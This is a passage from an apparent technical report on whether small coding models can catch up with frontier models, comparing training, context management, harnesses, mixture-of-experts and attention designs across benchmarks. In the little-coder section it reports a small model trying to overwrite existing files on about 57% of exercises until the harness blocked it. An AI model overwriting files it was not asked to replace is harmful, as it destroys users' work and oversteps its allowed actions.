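| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 63.4 → 73.0 | 74.5 → 86.6 | 11.1 | 13.6 |
| NL2Repo-Bench | 36.2 → 42.3 | 47.2 → 55.9 | 11.0 | 13.6 |

The gap in points between the 27B model and the flagship widened on three of the four benchmarks. As a share of the flagship's score, the 27B model gained ground on DeepSWE 1.1, from 62% to 75%, and stayed about level on Terminal-Bench and NL2Repo-Bench. The two flagships may differ in size, so their gains may not come from training alone. But the flagship also rose 35 points on DeepSWE 1.1, so the 27B model's jump there looks much less like catching up.

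Reinforcement learning may even help larger models more, because a stronger model solves more of its training tasks, giving it more successes to learn from. In Han and colleagues' study, reinforcement learning with test results alone raised the 30B model's score by 1.9 points and lowered the 4B model's by 1.6. With the checklist added, the 30B model gained 4.3 points over its fine-tuned version and the 4B model gained 1.1. Chance could explain some of these small differences, and nobody has published the same comparison between a 30B model and one of frontier size.

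Small models have one advantage in that each practice attempt takes less computing power, so a fixed budget covers more attempts. This helps companies with little computing power more than it helps small models catch up with the frontier, because the largest companies can run long training on models of every size. Shen and colleagues expect reinforcement learning to become the main way to improve models once no stronger teacher exists, and the developers of the largest models reach that point first.

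## Can better context management close the gap?

A language model has no memory between the steps of a coding session, so the harness normally resends the whole session each time, including the instructions, the bug report, every file the agent has opened and every test log. Context management means keeping some of this text and cutting the rest, summarising it or fetching it later. It is the only technique on the forecasters' list that directly affects which problems an agent can solve, but as with training, it narrows the gap only if small models gain more from it than large ones.

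### How a session fills the window

A harness's fixed instructions and tool descriptions take up context before any work starts. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) measured them at 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line. A small model on one graphics card may have room for only about 32,000 tokens, because the context and the weights share the card's memory. Claude Code's fixed text would fill about half of that.

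Tool output then takes up most of the context window. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, recorded an agent working on a Django bug. On the fifth turn, one command returned 683 lines, or 26,684 characters. That is about 6,700 tokens at four characters per token, and a harness without context management would resend them on every later turn, adding about 370,000 input tokens in total by turn 60. Caching reduces the computation needed for repeated text, but the text still takes up room in the window. Lewis's harness cut the excerpt to 512 characters at turn 60 and kept the full text outside the window.

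Without such cuts, many sessions overflow the context window. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran four models on SWE-bench Verified with no context management. On average, 78.7% of runs overflowed a window of 32,000 tokens and 8.7% overflowed one of 128,000. No run overflowed with any of the management methods they tried.

### Does accuracy fall before the window is full?

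Models may also use long text less well even when it fits in their context window. *LongHarness Bench* (Pham, Nguyen et al., 2026) tested this with puzzles over very long inputs, such as finding every pair of equivalent programs in 100,000 tokens of code. When the models read the whole input at once, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 60% of the puzzles correctly, the open-weight GLM-5.3 9.5% and Qwen3.8-27B none. The puzzles also require long reasoning, and Qwen3.8-27B ran at a lower thinking effort than the other two, so input length alone may not explain its score.

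Evidence from coding sessions is weaker. Lewis gave Qwen3.6-35B-A3B a window of 262,144 tokens and ran it on 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. It solved 102 with the full history and 101 when the harness shortened old tool output. The shortening removed only about 7% of the text per turn, so this was a mild test of context management.

*ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on chains of related bugs in one project. Averaged over seven models, agents solved 36.9% of the bugs when they kept their conversation from earlier bugs and 36.5% when they started each bug with an empty conversation. When agents kept the full history within each bug but started fresh between bugs, their success rate fell from 57% on the first bug to 28% on the third. But when the researchers replaced the agents' earlier edits with the correct fixes, later bugs were no harder than the first. Most of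 the decline came from faulty code that the agents had left behind, not from the length of the conversation.

A compressed copy of Qwen3.6-27B solved about five more of Terminal-Bench 2.1's 89 tasks when the harness condensed its conversation early. This is the clearest sign that a small model codes better with less text in its context. The best-measured harm from long coding sessions is that they overflow the context window.

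### One bug fix, counted three ways

The table follows an invented bug fix in a 32,000-token window, counting only the instructions and the tool output. The masking harness keeps the two latest outputs whole and replaces each older one with a 100-token note. Once the session passes 85% of the window, the summarising harness replaces everything except the instructions and the latest output with a 1,000-token summary.

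| Step | New tokens | Full history | Masking | Summarising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read instructions and bug report | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Search the code | 4,000 | 7,000 | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| Open a file | 8,000 | 15,000 | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| Run the failing test | 6,000 | 21,000 | 17,100 | 21,000 |
| Open a second file | 9,000 | 30,000 | 18,200 | 13,000 |
| Edit the second file | 1,000 | 31,000 | 13,300 | 14,000 |
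| Run the tests again | 6,000 | 37,000 (too long) | 10,400 | 20,000 |

With the full history, the run ends before the model gets the test results. With masking, it gets them, but it must reopen both files if the tests fail. Summarising takes an extra model call to read the 18,000 tokens of older output, and the model loses whatever the summary leaves out.

### What each method loses

**Retrieval.** Coding agents already search a repository and open only the parts they need, but the search can miss something relevant. In the puzzles by Pham and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol found all the matching programs 44% of the time when it read all the text, but never when it had to search the same text, stored as files, in OpenCode.

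In *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025), masking old tool output halved an agent's cost, and the agent solved as many tasks as it did with summarising, or slightly more. A hybrid of the two methods was 7% cheaper than masking alone. The two methods were also close in the comparison by Fan and colleagues. At 32,000 tokens, summarising averaged 46.3% on SWE-bench Verified across the four models and masking averaged 44.9%. At 128,000 tokens, masking was ahead by less than a point. The cheapest method on average was to mask first and summarise only if the session was still too long.

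Both methods can lower performance when an agent needs early details much later. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested context compression in *Beyond the Model* using ProgramBench, where an agent writes a whole program from scratch. Compression lowered Qwen3.7-Max's score by 4.9 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro's by 3.9. The timing of context reduction may matter too. The harness in *CTXAgent* (2026) lets the model summarise its own session, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so whenever it finished an exercise and moved to the next. Its context stayed under 80,000 tokens, while in Claude Code it reached 277,000.

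**Fresh context for sub-tasks.** A harness can hand part of the work to a sub-agent, a separate session that starts without the main session's context and returns only a short report. Jin and colleagues tested one setup in which the main agent described each edit in words and a sub-agent made it. Even with all earlier bugs correctly fixed, GPT-5.4-mini's score fell from 61.8% to 36.2% and GPT-5.4-nano's from 64.8% to 37.8%, while Claude Opus 4.7 lost only a point. OpenAI has not published the sizes of its two light models, but the result suggests that weaker models are worse at delegating. Hu and colleagues found that general-purpose sub-agents lowered scores on ProgramBench, while specialised ones, such as a final reviewer, raised them by 4.5 to 5.9 points.

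Some harnesses store masked output in files and give the model a tool to read it back. Fan and colleagues found that models never used this tool in 36 of 64 experimental settings, and that adding the tool did not improve on masking alone. Their harness also stores a task plan separately and shows it to the model at every turn, which helped a weak model far more. Nemotron-3 30B ended 68.6% of its SWE-bench runs without editing any file when it had no plan, compared with 27.8% when it had one.

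### The little-coder experiment

The strongest reason to think that harnesses hold small models back is that the same weights can score very differently in different harnesses. In *Honey, I Shrunk the Coding Agent*, itayinbarr ran a compressed copy of a 9.7-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on a laptop, with a context window of 32,768 tokens. The model was tested on Aider Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises in six languages, and got a second attempt at each exercise after seeing the failed tests. In the harness of Aider, an open-source coding assistant, it solved 43 exercises, or 19.11%. In little-coder, a harness that itayinbarr designed for small models, it averaged 45.56% over two runs.

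To manage context, Little-coder points the model to the exercise's instructions before any editing and adds at most about 500 tokens of tool advice and algorithm notes per turn. Much of the rest of the harness guards against unhelpful behavior. It blocks the model from overwriting existing files, which the model tried to do on about 57% of the exercises. It cuts off thinking after 2,048 tokens, which happened about 0.9 times per exercise. It also repairs badly formatted commands and stops repetitive loops.

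The result shows that Aider's harness suited this model badly. itayinbarr did not switch the changes off one at a time, so it is unclear which of them mattered. Little-coder also let the model work for up to 20 turns, while Aider allowed two model calls per exercise, so some of the gain may come from extra work rather than better use of context. Aider ran only once, and the exercises are much smaller than repository tasks.

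The small model in little-coder also beat Aider's published scores for some much larger models, including GPT-4.5 and OpenAI's 120B open-weight model. Those models ran in Aider, though, so they would need to be tested in little-coder too to show whether the small model gained more from it than they would.

In a later test on harder tasks, little-coder scored 24.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on a laptop with an 8 GB graphics card, according to Daily News' *Local LLM Developers Compare Lightweight Coding Harnesses*, a short item on a news aggregator. The item gives no score for the same model in another harness. Frontier models score above 80% on the next version of the benchmark, so even a large harness effect would leave most of the gap.

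### How much the harness matters on repository tasks

In *Pairing Matters*, Zhao, Poskitt and Lo (2026) tested three open-weight models in each of six harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The models were two small ones, GLM-4.7-Flash and the 24B Devstral Small, and the 80B Qwen3-Coder-Next.

| Harness | GLM-4.7-Flash | Devstral Small | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 51 | 44 | 61 |
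| OpenHands | 42 | 54 | 63 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 49 | 22 | 57 |
| SWE-agent | 51 | 31 | 22 |
| AutoCodeRover | 28 | 27 | 19 |
| Agentless | 23 | 17 | 39 |

The choice of harness changed one model's score by up to 44 points. The last two harnesses follow fixed stages instead of letting the model choose each action, and the researchers ran them without some of their usual testing steps. Across the other four harnesses, GLM-4.7-Flash's score varied by only 9 points, but Devstral Small's varied by 32 and Qwen3-Coder-Next's by 41. In the worst of these pairings, Qwen3-Coder-Next in SWE-agent, 95% of unsuccessful runs got stuck in a loop or used up their budget.

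Smaller models did not save tokens either. Thirteen of the 18 pairings solved fewer tasks and used more tokens per solved task than two 2025 frontier models, Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5, running in OpenHands. The researchers had to estimate token use for those two models. They ran each pairing only once, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

Liu and Han found much smaller effects with newer models and three harnesses that developers use in production. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, switching harnesses changed the outcome of 13% of tasks in the median comparison, the same share as rerunning the same harness. Switching models changed the outcome of 26%. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) likewise reports differences of 0 to 8 points between harnesses for the same model, although tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to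 40.

Qwen3.8-27B was an exception in Liu and Han's results. It solved 78.2% of the easier tasks in Claude Code and 79.3% in mini-SWE-agent, but only 70.1% in OpenCode. When an answer hit the output limit, OpenCode did not ask the model to continue, which is the kind of mismatch that is easy to fix once found. Thirty-four runs ended this way, and 33 of them failed.

Qwen3.8-27B stayed far behind Claude Opus 5.5 even in its best harness. Opus solved at least 93% of the easier tasks in every harness. On the 45 hardest tasks, Opus solved 36 to 38 and Qwen solved 14 to 20, depending on the harness. Better context management would not have prevented many of Qwen's failures. In mini-SWE-agent, which never shortens the history, 11 of Qwen's 45 runs overflowed the context window, but most of those were on tasks that Qwen also failed in the other two harnesses.

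### Do small models gain more than large ones?

In the most direct test, Fan and colleagues ran three sizes of NVIDIA's Nemotron-3 in the same harness and changed only the context management and the window size. The managed rows use masking, then summarising, and the scores are percentages of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved.

| Window | Context management | 30B | 120B | 550B | Lead of 550B over 30B |
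|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | None | 9.4 | 11.4 | 6.4 | −3.0 |
| 32,000 | Managed | 21.2 | 42.2 | 55.6 | 34.4 |
| 64,000 | None | 20.8 | 34.0 | 29.4 | 8.6 |
| 64,000 | Managed | 25.8 | 41.8 | 63.4 | 37.6 |
| 128,000 | None | 24.8 | 40.2 | 59.8 | 35.0 |
| 128,000 | Managed | 25.2 | 44.0 | 65.8 | 40.6 |

At every window size, context management helped the largest model most and widened the gap. With a 128,000-token window, it worked for a median of 70 to 74 turns, against 39 to 42 for the 30B model, so it benefited more from extra room.

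Context management narrows the gap more if small models have to run in a small context window and large ones don't. At 32,000 tokens, it raised the 30B model from 9.4% to 21.2%, close to the 25% the model reached with a window four times as large. Context management can therefore make up for much of the handicap of a small window, but not for the model being weaker.

Nemotron-3 30B does not represent the best small models well, since a compressed copy of Qwen3.6-27B has solved 68.6% of the same benchmark in another harness. A stronger small model may work for longer and gain more from context management. Lewis gave four open-weight models a window of 20,480 tokens and compared keeping the full history with using a package that shortened old output and interrupted loops. All four did better with the package. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B went from 43 to 72 of the 169 tasks, and a dense Qwen3.8 model went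 from 32 to 54. With a window of 262,144 tokens, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved 102 without the package. The package therefore recovered only about half of what the model lost by having the smaller window.

Other parts of the harness helped the small model more. In Fan and colleagues' tests at 128,000 tokens, replacing a plain command line with ready-made tools for reading and editing files raised the 30B model's score by 15 points but lowered the 550B model's by 3.6. With only the command line, the 30B model often called tools it had learned in training but did not have. The task plan raised the 30B model's score by 11.6 points and lowered the 550B model's by 2.0. With each model in its best setup at that window size, the gap was still about 43 points.

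Two studies suggest that the benefit depends on the kind of task. Hu and colleagues compared OpenCode, the more complex harness, with mini-SWE-agent across ten models, which they did not choose for small size. On SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode led by about 6 points with Qwen3-Max and by 2.7 points with the stronger Qwen3.7-Max. On ProgramBench, where the agent has to plan and write a whole program, only the strongest models gained consistently from OpenCode.

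Small models do best on routine work. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models*, used an AI agent to redesign harnesses for three small models on seven business tasks. With the new harness, the small model matched a frontier model in 7 of the 21 model-task pairs. On budget requests, for example, Gemma 4 26B-A4B rose from 75.0% to 98.3%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 97.3% in the ordinary harness. The method worked best when every request followed the same steps, because the harness could then contain the plan. Stronger small models also gained more than weaker ones. A developer who makes the same kind of change every week might see a similar benefit, but a harness designer can work out less in advance for unfamiliar bugs.

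The long-input puzzles show the largest catch-up. With the best harness for each model, Qwen3.8-27B rose from 0% to 38.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol from 60% to 68%, which halved the gap. But the starting scores came from models with no way to search the text. Every coding agent can search, so coding benchmark scores already include this gain. Qwen3.8-27B's deficit on DeepSWE 1.1, for example, was measured in Claude Code, which also summarises long sessions automatically.

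### Mismatched harnesses and weak judgement

Some of a measured gap can come from testing both models in a harness that suits only one of them. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) tested models in four harnesses on 100 command-line tasks. Tmax-9B, a 9B model trained for such tasks, had its lowest score, 47.1%, in the terminus-2 harness. GLM-5.2, with 744 billion total parameters, had its highest score, 84.2%, in the same harness. Tmax-9B reached 57.7% in mini-SWE-agent, so comparing each model in its best harness narrowed the gap from 37 points to 26.5.

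Part of the remaining gap was in judgement. Suvarna and colleagues asked each model to score the same logs of 32 finished attempts at each task, then took the attempt with the highest score. An attempt chosen at random was correct 42.0% of the time, compared with 55.4% for Tmax-9B's choice and 64.6% for GLM-5.2's. A perfect judge would have reached 85.0%. Both models read the same logs, cut to the same length, so better context management cannot account for the difference between them. On one task where only one of the 32 attempts had worked, Qwen3.5-9B rated 31 as successes.

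The small models were also too confident before they started. On average, Tmax-9B overestimated its chance of solving each task by 22 points and Qwen3.5-9B by 38, compared with 13 for GLM-5.2. A harness can force an agent to run tests before it stops, but the model still has to choose tests that would expose the fault and recognise bad results.

Models of 24 to 30 billion parameters show signs of the same weakness. Zhao and colleagues sorted each failed run by its main cause, using AI reviewers that initially agreed on 71% of the labels. Loops, exhausted budgets and broken exchanges between model and harness, which better software might prevent, caused 43% of GLM-4.7-Flash's failures and 26% of Devstral Small's. Nearly all the other failures ended with a patch that was wrong, incomplete, insufficiently tested or made to the wrong files. Better retrieval might help an agent find the right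 files, but preventing most of these failures would require a model that writes better code or notices its own mistakes.

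## What does mixture of experts buy a small model?

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model stores many more weights than it uses for any one token. For a small model, the main benefit is speed. It can generate text several times faster than a dense model of similar total size on the same machine. Published comparisons do not show that it also solves more coding tasks. But because an MoE model uses few of its weights at a time, people can keep most of them in slower, cheaper memory and run a much larger model on one graphics card.

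### How a router chooses the experts

A language model is a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which draws on earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token on its own and usually holds most of the layer's weights. In a dense model, every token goes through the same block. An MoE model replaces it with many smaller blocks, called experts, and adds a router, a small set of weights that gives each expert a score for the current token. Only the experts with the highest scores run, and the layer adds up their outputs:

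y = S(x) + Σ gᵢEᵢ(x), where gᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / Σ e^(sⱼ)

Here x is the list of numbers that represents the token, sᵢ is the router's score for expert i, Eᵢ(x) is that expert's output, and gᵢ is the weight on that output. Both sums cover only the chosen experts. S is a shared expert, which many MoE models run for every token.

Suppose a layer has four experts plus a shared one, and runs the two highest-scoring of the four for each token. For one token, the router's scores are 2, 1, 0 and −1, so the first two experts run, with weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If the first outputs (4, 0) and the second (0, 2), their weighted sum is (2.92, 0.54). The shared expert outputs (1, 1), so the result is (3.92, 1.54). The other two experts aren't computed for this token, but they still take up memory.

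Real models have far more experts. Unsloth's *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B-MTP-GGUF*, a copy of that model's card, lists 256 per layer. Each token uses eight of them plus a shared one, or about 3.5% of the expert weights. The model's two parameter counts imply that the experts hold roughly 33 billion weights, of which about 1.2 billion run for each token. Most of the rest of the 3 billion active parameters are in the attention parts, which every token uses.

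The router chooses experts anew for each token in every layer. Despite the name, developers do not assign subjects to the experts. The router learns its choices during training, when it can end up sending most tokens to a few experts and leaving the others barely trained. To prevent this, Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, add a training penalty for uneven use.

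### Total parameters, active parameters and speed

The total parameter count determines how much memory the weights take up, while the active count determines how much the machine has to read and compute for each token. On a personal computer, reading weights from memory is usually the slower step, so dividing the memory's speed by the data read per token gives an upper limit on how fast the model can generate text. The table assumes 4 bits per weight and a memory speed of 614 GB per second, which Thinking Machines also assumes in its speed comparisons.

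| Model | Memory for the weights | Read per token | Ceiling, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B (dense) | 13.5 GB | 13.5 GB | 45 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 17.5 GB | 1.5 GB | 409 |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 13.2 GB | 2.7 GB | 227 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 198.5 GB | 8.5 GB | 72 |

Inkling 2 Mini has 3.4 billion active parameters but performs 5.4 billion weight reads per token because 12 of its 24 layers run three times.

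For a coding agent, the difference in time can be large. On the Artificial Analysis index, Qwen3.8-27B writes about 110,000 tokens per task, which would take at least 40 minutes at 45 tokens per second. Inkling 2 Mini writes about 152,000 tokens per task, but at its maximum speed it would finish in 11 minutes.

Actual speeds are lower than these ceilings. oaoage's *Qwen4-35B-A3B* (2026) reports about 330 tokens per second on an NVIDIA H200 server card for the newest small Qwen model, which has about 3.8 billion active parameters. The H200 reads about 4,800 GB per second from memory, so the ceiling would be about 630 tokens per second even at 16 bits per weight. The measured speed is about half that, although the test used a form of speculative decoding to speed up generation.

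Real 4-bit files are also larger than the table suggests. *Small coding models on Terminal-Bench 2* (2026) lists 16.8 GB for Qwen3.6-27B and 22.1 GB for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. On a 24 GB card, the dense model leaves about 7 GB for the context and the MoE model leaves less than 2 GB. So although MoE makes a model faster, it doesn't reduce the memory needed for its weights.

The number of facts a model stores also seems to depend on its total parameters, as Li's results on factual questions suggested. Thinking Machines tested this by building a research version of Inkling 2 Mini with an adjustable number of loops. More loops mean more computation per token with the same weights. With more loops, the model's scores rose on tests of reasoning over long contexts but not on knowledge tests.

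### Dense and MoE models from the same family

The best available test of whether MoE makes a model more capable is to compare dense and MoE versions that one developer released in the same generation. Alibaba Cloud published scores for two such pairs in one table, one of them Google's Gemma 4 models. Scores for the third pair come from that table and from Alibaba Cloud's post on Qwen3.6-27B, which describes the same test conditions. Each cell gives the dense model's score first.

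| Dense model and MoE model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 75.0 / 70.0 | 51.2 / 44.6 | 41.6 / 40.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B and Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 52.0 / 17.4 | 35.7 / 13.8 | 42.9 / 34.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 77.2 / 73.4 | 53.5 / 49.5 | 59.3 / 51.5 |

The dense model led in all nine comparisons, even though the Qwen MoE models have 30% more total parameters than their dense siblings. Some of the gaps are small enough to be chance, but chance is unlikely to explain all nine. The Terminal-Bench scores are averages of five runs, so the 7.8-point gap between the two Qwen3.6 models is probably real.

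The MoE version of Gemma scores 35 points below the other Gemma model on SWE-bench Verified, but it probably isn't that much worse at programming. The two are only 2 points apart on GPQA Diamond and 3 apart on LiveCodeBench. Alibaba ran SWE-bench in its own harness, which may have suited the smaller MoE model poorly and widened the gap.

These pairs cannot isolate the effect of the design, because neither company has said how much computing power it used to train each model. Differences in training can easily outweigh the difference in design. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 51.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, ten points above the older dense Qwen3.5-27B, and was within two points of it on both versions of SWE-bench.

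Adding far more experts did not help much on repository tasks either. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B has about 15 times as many total parameters as Qwen3.5-27B, but *Qwen3.6 27B GGUF* reports scores of 76.2 and 75.0 for them on SWE-bench Verified, 50.9 and 51.2 on Pro, and 69.3 for both on a version with other programming languages. The large model was clearly ahead only on Terminal-Bench 2.0, by 52.5 to 41.6. In the same family, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B scored 49.4 on that test and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 40.5. Scores for the three MoE models rose with total parameters, but active parameters rose too, so either could be responsible.

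Inkling 2 Mini, a mixture-of-experts model, and Qwen3.8-27B are nearly the same size, with 26.4 and 27 billion total parameters. They tie on the Artificial Analysis index, and Inkling 2 Mini leads on DeepSWE 1.1 by 48.2 to 42.2, although the test setups differed. *Thinking Machines Ships Inkling 2 Mini* (Faisal, 2026) summarises Thinking Machines' own comparisons, in which Inkling 2 Mini also leads on SWE-bench Verified and three other coding tests. Thinking Machines acknowledges that Qwen3.8-27B is ahead on some others.

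Inkling 2 Mini reaches this level with far less computation. Artificial Analysis estimates the saving at about 2.8 times, although multiplying its figures for active parameters and output tokens gives about 3.6. The comparison shows that a small MoE model can match a dense one of the same size, but not that MoE added any ability, because Inkling 2 Mini is also three months newer, comes from a different company and uses looping.

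### What scaling laws predict

Researchers can control for training by building many small models under the same conditions and fitting a formula to the results. Ludziejewski and colleagues trained more than 280 models, dense and MoE, with up to 5 billion total parameters. Their formula for the loss is:

L = aÊ^δ N^(α + γ ln Ê) + bÊ^ω D^(β + ζ ln Ê) + c

N is the number of active parameters, D is the number of training tokens and Ê is an adjusted count of the experts. The constant c is the loss that no model can avoid, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. For a fixed number of experts, the formula is the scaling law for dense models with a constant added. The number of experts changes how quickly the model-size term and the data term shrink as N and D grow.

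At equal training compute, the formula predicts that more experts always help, as long as the developer also reduces the active parameters and trains on more text. With 10²² arithmetic operations, the best dense model has 18.8 billion parameters and trains on 89 billion tokens. The best model with 32 experts has 12.2 billion active parameters and trains on 137 billion tokens. It needs more memory, though, because it has many more parameters in total.

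Ludziejewski and colleagues found that an MoE model can outperform a dense model that takes up the same memory, even though the dense model uses all its weights for every token. An MoE model needs less computation per training token, so it can train on more text with the same compute. In their tests with 1.1 billion total parameters and equal training compute, MoE models with two and four experts reached a lower loss than the dense model and used 36% and 61% less computation per token at inference.

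The advantage disappears when the training budget is large and the memory is small. The table gives the number of experts the formula predicts is best, where 1 means a dense model. It assumes 16 bits per weight and room for 16,000 tokens of context.

| Training budget (operations) | 24 GB card | 80 GB card | Server with 640 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 16 | 32 or more | 32 or more |
| 10²² | 4 | 16 | 32 or more |
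| 10²³ | 1 | 8 | 32 or more |
| 10²⁴ | 1 | 1 | 16 |

Today's small models are probably in the lower rows. Training a dense 27B model on one trillion tokens takes about 1.6 × 10²³ operations, and *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* describes trillions of tokens in a single intermediate stage of training. At 4 bits per weight, a 24 GB card holds about the number of weights assumed in the 80 GB column, where a dense model becomes the best choice at 10²⁴ operations. With that much training, a small model has learned most of what it can from more text, so its size is the main limit and it does better using every weight for each token. This agrees with the Qwen and Gemma pairs, where the dense models were ahead.

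The table's last column shows that a developer with a large server should still use many experts at every budget, so the formula predicts that MoE helps large frontier models more than small ones. This seems to hold in practice. Qwen's 2.4-trillion-parameter flagship has 512 experts per layer and runs 11 of them for each token, including a shared one. A dense model of that size would read 25 times as many weights per token.

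These predictions are for loss on text rather than success at coding, and they extrapolate a long way from models of 5 billion parameters or fewer. The experiments also used one large expert per token, while current models run several small ones. Ludziejewski and colleagues expect smaller experts to make MoE more efficient, which would shift the table in its favour. Shared experts seem to help too, since models with them did significantly better than models without them in *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025).

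### Keeping experts in ordinary memory

Programs such as llama.cpp can keep the attention parts of an MoE model in a graphics card's fast, expensive memory and the experts in a desktop computer's ordinary memory (RAM), which is much slower but easier to expand. The computer's main processor then runs the experts, which works because each token uses only a few of them.

The table assumes 4 bits per weight and RAM that reads 80 GB per second, a reasonable figure for a recent desktop. It treats every weight as if it were in RAM, so a model with its attention parts on the card could run somewhat faster. One row is Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 125 billion total parameters according to *Qwen4's architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B* (Constantin, 2026).

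| Model | Memory for the weights | Read per token | Ceiling, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B (dense) | 13.5 GB | 13.5 GB | 6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next (80B, 3B active) | 40 GB | 1.5 GB | 53 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next (125B, 6B active) | 62.5 GB | 3 GB | 27 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 198.5 GB | 8.5 GB | 9 |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | 1,200 GB | 47.5 GB | 1.7 |

A desktop with a 24 GB card and 64 GB of RAM can therefore run an 80B model at a usable speed, even though the model is too big for the card. With enough RAM, the 397B model can also run, but slowly. Some people compress the experts to about 2 bits per weight to fit even larger models. The 2.4-trillion-parameter model is impractical on any ordinary desktop, because reading its weights from a solid-state drive at 10 GB per second would take almost five seconds per token, or about 13 hours for an answer of 10,000 tokens.

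Offloading is less suited to coding agents than these speeds suggest. Agents read far more text than they write, and a computer processes a long prompt in large batches. A batch of a thousand tokens is likely to use nearly every expert, so the main processor has to do a lot of arithmetic before the first word of the answer appears. The same spread of tokens across experts also makes speculative decoding less effective for MoE models. In Jain's logs, typical waits for long new prompts with Gemma 4 26B-A4B already exceed a minute.

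A larger model is also not always better at coding. Qwen3.6-27B beat the older Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, so the extra memory helps only if the larger model is about as recent. Within one generation, size can matter a great deal. Thinking Machines reports an index score of 31 for Inkling 2 Small and 20 for Inkling 2 Mini, but Inkling 2 Small has 594 billion parameters and would need almost 300 GB of memory at 4 bits per parameter.

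This makes "tens of billions of parameters" a poor stand-in for "runs on one card". The best coding model for a particular desktop depends on its RAM and the speed the user will accept, as well as the card's memory. A forecast about one-card machines could come true because people run 100B models on them, even if models of 20 to 40 billion parameters do not improve.

Alibaba released Qwen4-35B-A3B on 4 December 2026. Its name gives 35 billion parameters, but Qwen's page for the model lists 57 billion. TrustList's *Qwen4-35B-A3B* (2026) attributes the difference to about 20 billion parameters of n-gram embeddings, a large lookup table for short sequences of tokens, and 2 billion for predicting several tokens at once. At 4 bits, the weights take 17.5 GB without these additions and 28.5 GB with them, so the full model would not fit on a 24 GB card. But each token should need only a few entries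 from the lookup table, so the table could probably stay in system RAM without slowing the model much.

According to oaoage, the launch post describes the model as level with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and ahead of it in places. If that holds for coding, about 35 billion parameters plus a lookup table now reach the performance that took 125 billion in August.

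## Does multi-head latent attention make a model code better?

Multi-head latent attention (MLA) can help a model code, but only indirectly. It shrinks the data a model keeps about earlier tokens, so a longer coding session fits on the same graphics card. In controlled comparisons it has changed output quality only slightly, sometimes for the worse. Few small models from 2026 use it, because most of their developers shrink the same data in other ways.

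### How a model uses earlier tokens

To write the next line of a program, a model needs information from earlier in the text, such as a variable's name or the type a function returns. The attention part of each layer supplies it. For every token, the layer computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of all the tokens so far, and a closer match gives a token more weight. The output is the weighted sum of the values:

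o = Σ aⱼvⱼ, where aⱼ = e^(q·kⱼ/√d) / Σ e^(q·kᵢ/√d)

Here q is the current token's query, kⱼ and vⱼ are token j's key and value, d is the number of entries in the query and in each key, and aⱼ is token j's weight. If three tokens have exponents of 3, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the output is mostly the first token's value. Each layer does this in parallel in many units called heads, each with its own queries, keys and values.

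The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so the software computes them once and stores them in the KV cache. Without this cache, the model has to process the whole conversation again, which caused the waits of over a minute in Jain's logs.

Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, give a formula for the size of the cache. For a single session, it is:

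cache size = 2 × T × L × H × d × s

The 2 is there because the cache stores both a key and a value. T is the number of tokens, L the number of layers that keep a cache, H the number of heads stored per layer, d the length of each head's key or value, and s the bytes per number, usually two. The cache also takes time to use, because the model has to read all of it for every new token. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Head Low-Rank Attention*, write that in long contexts reading the cache takes more time than the arithmetic.

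### Sharing keys and values between heads

The simplest way to shrink the cache is to reduce H. In grouped-query attention, every head keeps its own query, but several heads share one key and one value. If 64 heads share eight sets of keys and values, the cache is an eighth of the size. Multi-query attention takes this to the extreme, with one set for all heads.

Sharing keys and values between attention heads reduces quality only slightly if the groups are small enough. *Grouped Value Attention* (2026) summarises the original experiments, in which a modest number of groups gave quality close to ordinary attention and speed close to the multi-query version. Most open-weight models that people run at home now use grouped-query attention in at least some layers.

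### How MLA compresses the cache

The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced MLA in 2024 with its V2 model and kept it for V3. Instead of storing fewer keys and values, the model stores one short list of numbers per token from which it can derive them all. The equations in *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) come down to four steps:

- c = W₁h
- k = W₂c
- v = W₃c
- p = RoPE(W₄h)

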